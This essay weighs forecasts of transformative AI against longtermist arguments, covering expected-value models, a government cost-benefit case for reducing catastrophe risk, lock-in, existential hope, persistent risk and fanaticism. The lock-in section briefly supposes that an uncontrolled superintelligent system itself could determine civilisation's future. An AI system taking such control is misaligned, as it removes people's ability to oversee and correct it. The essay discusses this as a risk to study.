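Researchers seem to worry more about inequality and authoritarian control than about AI pursuing the wrong goals. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, around 70% thought that authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks for the period from 2025 to 2030. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic results above 10% for inequality and unemployment, and also for the centralisation of power. Their examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, about 0.1% of yearly world output, so these answers do not imply a lasting disaster.

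The industrial revolution is an uncertain guide to how AI would affect welfare because British workers eventually gained mostly through wages. Factory owners needed more and more workers, and governments needed their taxes, military service and, later, votes. If AI can do every job, employers no longer have to compete for workers, and governments may depend much less on the people they rule. Whether most people benefit would then depend on who owns the machines and what governments make the owners share. The share need not be large if output grows enough. For example, if AI raised world output tenfold and the population stayed the same, dividing a tenth of that output equally would give each person as much as today's average output per person.

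## What a near date adds to the longtermist argument

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive doesn't show whether anyone should welcome it. A short expected-value calculation separates the two questions. Let *a* be the probability that the event happens by 2076 and *q* the probability that it goes well if it happens. Let *B* be the benefit if it goes well and *L* the loss if it goes badly, both compared with a world in which it doesn't happen. The expected value is:

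*a[qB − (1 − q)L]*

The probability of arrival multiplies all the other terms, so it changes the size of the result but not its sign. The sign depends on whether the loss is more than *q*/(1 − *q*) times the benefit.

| Chance that it goes well | The event is worth having if the loss is less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | the benefit |
| 80% | 4 times the benefit |
| 90% | 9 times the benefit |
| 99% | 99 times the benefit |

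If *q* is 80%, the benefit is 100 and the loss is 300, the event is worth 12 when *a* is 60% and 18 when *a* is 90%. If the loss is 500 instead, those values become −12 and −18. An earlier forecast raises *a*, so it should make an optimist more hopeful and a pessimist more worried.

For a longtermist, the loss could easily be more than four times the benefit. Suppose the future would be worth *V* without the event and 1.2*V* after a good outcome. The benefit is 0.2*V*, while extinction would lose *V*, five times as much. If a good outcome would double the value of the future, the loss equals the benefit, and an 80% chance of success is more than enough. The size of the benefit depends largely on whether people would have reached the same good future anyway, perhaps a century later and more safely.

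MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates in *Better Futures* that bads such as suffering deserve four to ten times as much weight as goods such as happiness, which is a further reason to take losses seriously. With that weighting, an outcome with as much suffering as a good outcome has happiness would reach or pass the limit at *q* = 80%. But he expects people to create such bads less often than they miss chances to create goods. The extra weight also doesn't apply to extinction, which ends happiness without creating lasting suffering.

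The date can still affect the sign by changing *q*. If AI that arrives in 2050 has an 80% chance of going well, but AI that arrives in 2030 has only a 60% chance because developers had less time to make it safe, the acceptable loss falls from 4 times the benefit to 1.5 times.

### The value of acting

The value of the event is different from the value of doing something about it. An action that raises *q* by a small amount Δ*q* changes the expected value by:

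*a × Δq × (B + L)*

Turning a bad outcome into a good one both secures the benefit and avoids the loss, so the two add together. If *a* is 60%, the benefit is 100 and the loss is 500, raising *q* from 80% to 81% increases the event's expected value by 3.6, from −12 to −8.4. A pessimist therefore has as much reason to work on the outcome as an optimist does.

Raising the probability of the event, *a*, by Δ*a* changes the expected value by Δ*a*[*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*]. This change is negative if the expected loss from the event, (1 − *q*)*L*, is larger than the expected benefit, *qB*. Someone can therefore consistently support research on AI safety and oppose faster AI development.

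A high probability of arrival strengthens the case for action, because any given improvement in *q* is worth three times as much if *a* is 60% as if *a* is 20%. But none of the forecasts includes an estimate of Δ*q*. If Hyde is right that larger forces usually produce the same outcome whatever individuals attempt, Δ*q* is close to zero and an early date adds almost nothing. An early date could also lower Δ*q*, because researchers would have fewer years to work, or raise it, because they could study systems much like the ones that will matter instead of guessing at their design.

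### What "if it goes well" leaves open

Longtermists often say that such an event would greatly improve the human condition if it goes well. If "goes well" means that people end up much better off, this is nearly true by definition, and it is equally true of a world government or a new religion.

If "goes well" means something else, such as that AI systems do what their developers intend, the sentence has more content and could be false, because the developers might intend to keep the proceeds. Even someone who accepts the definition still needs evidence that the possible benefit is very large, that a good outcome is reasonably likely, that the benefit is large enough to justify the risk of loss, and that people can improve the odds.

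### The stakes for people alive now

Many people reject the usual longtermist premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. But if the event is near, people alive today will gain or suffer from it, and their interests may be reason enough to act.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make this case with the cost-benefit methods that American government agencies already use. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over a century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times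 the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a ten-year programme of pandemic monitoring, protective equipment, arms control and AI safety research, at a cost of less than $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in three steps:

1. The programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
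2. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, that comes to $646 billion.

The programme therefore passes the test without counting benefits to foreigners or distant generations. About 80% of the years of American life saved would go to people already alive, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion.

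This argument depends heavily on the date, because the same reduction in risk would bring a much smaller benefit if it came after fifty years instead of ten. The second row uses assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable. Both rows keep the population and the value of a life constant.

| Assumptions | Benefit if the risk falls in ten years | Benefit if the risk falls in fifty years |
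|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points, $7 million a life, 7% discount | $646 billion | $43 billion |
| 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life, 3% discount | $8 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

A fifty-year delay makes the programme a bad investment under the cautious assumptions. It remains a good investment under the others, but most of the benefit would no longer go to people alive today.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The cautious version breaks even at about one in 1,600, so there is little room for error. If the true risk were a tenth of what Ord's figures imply, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same reduction. The AI part has much more room for error because it costs at most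 $10 billion and would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world in 65,000.

Shulman and Thornley also argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave. No democracy would keep such a policy for long. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test and each further measure has less risk left to remove. If two measures would each halve the risk from engineered diseases, the first removes half of the original risk and the second only a quarter.

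The two approaches differ most on refuges, shelters from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. Refuges would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would spend on them what citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

Their calculation is about avoiding losses, but if the date is near, people alive now could also benefit. Bostrom's argument for launching superintelligence early rests on those possible benefits, so the interests of present people do not all favour caution.

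### Lock-in

A near event matters more to longtermists if its results would be hard to reverse. MacAskill (2019), in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, describes a scenario in which AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, and whoever controls it, or the system itself if nobody does, then determines the whole future of civilisation. He also describes a more general version, in which the decisive moment comes when people learn to engineer the motives and values of the next generation, whether through AI, genetics or some kind of brainwashing.

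An arrangement with a fixed 50% chance of collapsing each century lasts two centuries on average, while one with a 0.1% chance lasts a thousand. Lock-in makes an arrangement last longer, so it multiplies both *B* and *L*. This makes improving *q* more valuable but does not show whether the event is good on balance.

History offers little direct support for a collapse rate as low as 0.1%, since rulers die and rivals eventually overthrow their successors. MacAskill argues that AI could remove some of these causes of change. In *Better Futures*, he says lasting effects of this kind are likely soon, because people may gain much greater control over the future and face less disruption to their plans. This is a reason to take lock-in seriously, but nobody has observed it in any society.

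### Existential hope

Most writing on existential risk is about losses. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever people care about. It also introduces a parallel term for gains, "existential eucatastrophe", which is an event after which expected value is much greater than before. Existential hope is the chance of such an event.

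Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If the future was worth 100 in expectation and the chance of escape is 5%, the takeover reduces the expected value to about 5. That is an existential catastrophe even though recovery is still possible. If people then escape, the expected value returns to 100, which is a eucatastrophe. If they lose their last chance of escape, that is a second catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that the origin of life was probably a eucatastrophe too.

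Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, calls eucatastrophe the natural inverse of existential catastrophe and examines how useful the concept is likely to be in practice. One difficulty is that the size of the gain depends on what was likely beforehand. Suppose transformative AI is certain to come, has an 80% chance of going well and would otherwise destroy everything. If success is worth 100, it raises the expected value only modestly, from 80 to 100, while failure loses all 80. If the chance of success is only 10%, success multiplies the expected value by ten. A good result that was already likely may therefore not count as a eucatastrophe, however much it improves people's lives.

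### Better futures

MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that surviving the transition would secure only a small part of the future's potential value. He multiplies the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century ("Surviving") by the expected value of the future if people avoid one, as a share of the best feasible future ("Flourishing"). His illustrative figures, which are close to his own views, are 80% and 10%, so the expected value is 8% of the best feasible future.

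Eliminating the 20% risk of catastrophe would raise the total from 8% to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 100% would increase it from 8% to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Even raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. If *S* is Surviving and *F* is Flourishing, the ratio of the two possible gains is:

*S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]*

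| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 80% | 80% | equal |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 times |

The last two rows, which are not MacAskill's, show how much his conclusion depends on a low figure for Flourishing. He and Fin Moorhouse defend a low figure partly by treating value as a product of several factors, so that one serious failure can spoil an otherwise good future. If there were ten factors and society achieved 80% on each, the result would be 11% of the maximum. A future free of poverty and disease might still waste most of its potential, for example by mistreating digital minds.

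This is consistent with the claim that AI could greatly improve the human condition, since a world much better than today's might still be worth a tenth of MacAskill's best feasible future. But it means *B* has no single value. Someone who cares mainly about present people can be content with the lesser success, while someone who accepts MacAskill's figures should spend more effort on which kind of success AI brings.

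His percentages are judgements about futures that nobody can observe. He concedes that improving Flourishing may be harder than preventing a catastrophe, so he claims only that the two are of similar priority. His suggestions include giving AI good values as well as making it obedient, and preventing a few people from concentrating power. He warns against committing to any particular utopia now, and recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society can still choose among many futures.

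### Is this the most influential time?

Even if an important event is near, longtermists might do more good by saving their money for later. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that "We live during the hinge of history", but *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) rejects this claim. MacAskill calls one time more influential than another if a longtermist would rather give extra resources to someone working directly on the long-term future at that time. By this definition, a dramatic time may not be influential if people then know too little to act well.

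His 2019 post gives two main arguments. The first is a version of the burden-of-proof objection to claims about unusual times, and it leads him to put the probability that the present is the most influential time ever at only 0.1% to 1%. The second is that influence has grown with knowledge. A well-meaning person in 1600 had never heard of expected value or AI, and would probably have tried to spread moral views that now seem terrible. Even in 1990, hardly anyone had thought about risks from AI. People in the future will presumably know still more, so they could use the money better.

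Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, disputes both arguments. MacAskill starts from the assumption that a vast number of people will live in future. Mogensen points out that if this were certain, nobody would need to worry about extinction. He also shows that uncertainty about the number changes the starting probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is the last and a 90% chance that a million more follow. The expected number of centuries is about 900,000, which suggests a probability of roughly 1 in 900,000 that this one is the most influential of those that remain. The correct method averages the probability over the possibilities, and gives:

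*0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/1,000,000) ≈ 10%*

Mogensen's correction is right, and it removes a reason for dismissing the idea that this century is the most influential, but it adds no evidence for that idea. Nearly all of the 10% comes from the case in which this century is the most influential because no others follow, and the correction doesn't show that people today can prevent that outcome.

Mogensen objects to the claim that influence has grown over time, because earlier people shaped the opportunities of everyone after them. MacAskill can call earlier people less influential only if he counts much of what they did as investment rather than direct work, and he never clearly distinguishes the two.

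The argument for acting now doesn't depend on this being the most influential time. MacAskill says longtermism can hold if the present is only quite influential, or if there is a small chance that it is extremely influential. But he adds that people would still have to compare acting now with saving. In *Summary*, a digest of MacAskill's published paper, Harris notes that $1 growing at 5% a year becomes $17,000 after 200 years.

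A near date makes saving less attractive, because money saved until 2100 cannot influence an event in 2050. A dollar invested at 5% a year in 2026 would grow to about $37 by 2100. If there is a 60% chance that AI will have settled the long-term future by then, the saved dollar is worth about $15 in expectation. Spending now is better only if a dollar does at least 15 times as much good today as it would in 2100. That condition may well hold if AI safety is short of money and the important decisions are close, but a forecast of the date alone doesn't establish it.

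### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists who think existential risk is high often assume that it will soon fall. Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows why they need this assumption. In his simplest model, each century of human existence has value *v* and each carries the same risk of extinction *r*. The value of all future centuries is:

*V = v(1 − r)/r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*. The chance of survival rises by *fr*. Surviving gives this century's value plus that of everything after it, which together come to *v/r*, so the gain is:

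*fr × v/r = fv*

Halving this century's risk has the same value whether the risk is 20% or 2%, and removing it completely is worth no more than one extra century. A higher risk makes disaster more likely this century, but it also makes another disaster more likely soon afterwards, so the future being saved is likely to be shorter.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and falls afterwards.

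| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the risk now has very large value only if the danger is short and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad compares a short danger to facing a 20% daily chance of death for a weekend, and a lasting danger to facing it for a year. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but someone facing the year will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

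Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting a large fall in risk unconvincing. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how that would reduce risk a thousandfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more detailed economic argument that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and so spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the largest risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that countries have little incentive to pay for safety that benefits everyone.

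In *Against Longtermism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel expects the risk to rise because better technology will give more people the power to cause a disaster, by accident or on purpose. He argues that even at 1% a century, humanity could not last a million years, since the chance of surviving 10,000 such centuries is less than 1 in 10<sup>43</sup>.

One reply is that a small chance of lasting safety may be enough. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever, and a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth:

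*0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160 ≈ 1.7 centuries*

That is 17 times the value in the simplest model, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post made this point, and other commenters suggested that people living around distant stars could survive a disaster on Earth. Schwitzgebel conceded that his argument about rising risk might not succeed on its own.

Schwitzgebel also argues that nobody knows which actions today would help people a million years from now. He suggests that a nuclear war that nearly destroyed civilisation might improve humanity's long-term prospects, by delaying more dangerous technologies and teaching the survivors to be careful. He doesn't recommend such a war, but argues that a longtermist who came to believe this might have to, whereas anyone who cares about their own children has a simple reason to prevent it. One commenter replied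 that if the distant future is so hard to predict, Schwitzgebel cannot be confident that it will stay dangerous.

Transformative AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in charge of managing all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote but leaves it for another time, so his paper doesn't answer the version of the argument that matters most here. But an authority strong enough to prevent every disaster could also make its own rule permanent, so longtermists who rely on one would be accepting a risk of lock-in to reduce the risk of extinction.

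### Tiny probabilities

The reply that a small chance of lasting safety is enough raises a different problem. Schwitzgebel multiplies ten billion lives by a hundred million years to get 10<sup>18</sup>, which he treats as a number of lives. By that count, a one in a billion chance of saving them would be worth a billion lives. Anyone who accepts this arithmetic must give up almost any ordinary good for a remote enough chance of a large enough future. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and many see it as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning.

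The probability of transformative AI by 2076 is not tiny on most of the forecasts. But this answers only part of the worry, because the relevant number is the probability that a particular action changes the outcome. Shulman and Thornley put that probability at 1 in 1,000 for their $400 billion programme. A donor who paid $1 million of the cost would, in proportion, have a 1 in 400 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

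The case for the programme doesn't depend on an astronomical number of future lives, though acting on those odds sounds fanatical. The programme costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves in expectation, less than a third of the lowest official value of a life. It cuts each citizen's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800, and agencies routinely put a price on reductions as small as 1 in 10,000. A near date therefore helps answer the charge of fanaticism, because the benefits to people alive today are large enough to justify the spending. Longtermists who want to spend much more than cost-benefit analysis recommends still need to answer that charge.

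### Views that count only some people

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better only if it is better for particular people, and creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. Extinction is then bad mainly because of what it does to those who die. This view removes most of the value in the longtermist calculation but keeps the value of present lives, so the date matters a great deal. A person who is 30 in 2026 will be 56 in 2052 and 80 in 2076. If the event came in 2126, almost nobody alive today would still be living.

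Schwitzgebel's own position is less strict. He thinks people can reasonably care most about their children, less about their grandchildren and only a little about remote descendants. He recommends planning for the next several decades to a hundred years, and the years before 2076 fall well within that period. He favours major efforts to prevent extinction, and objects only to justifying them by what may happen in a million years.

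People who hold these views can therefore agree with longtermists about much of the work on a near event. They will disagree about refuges, about settling other galaxies, and about how long to delay a technology that could save people now living but might endanger everyone who could come after them.
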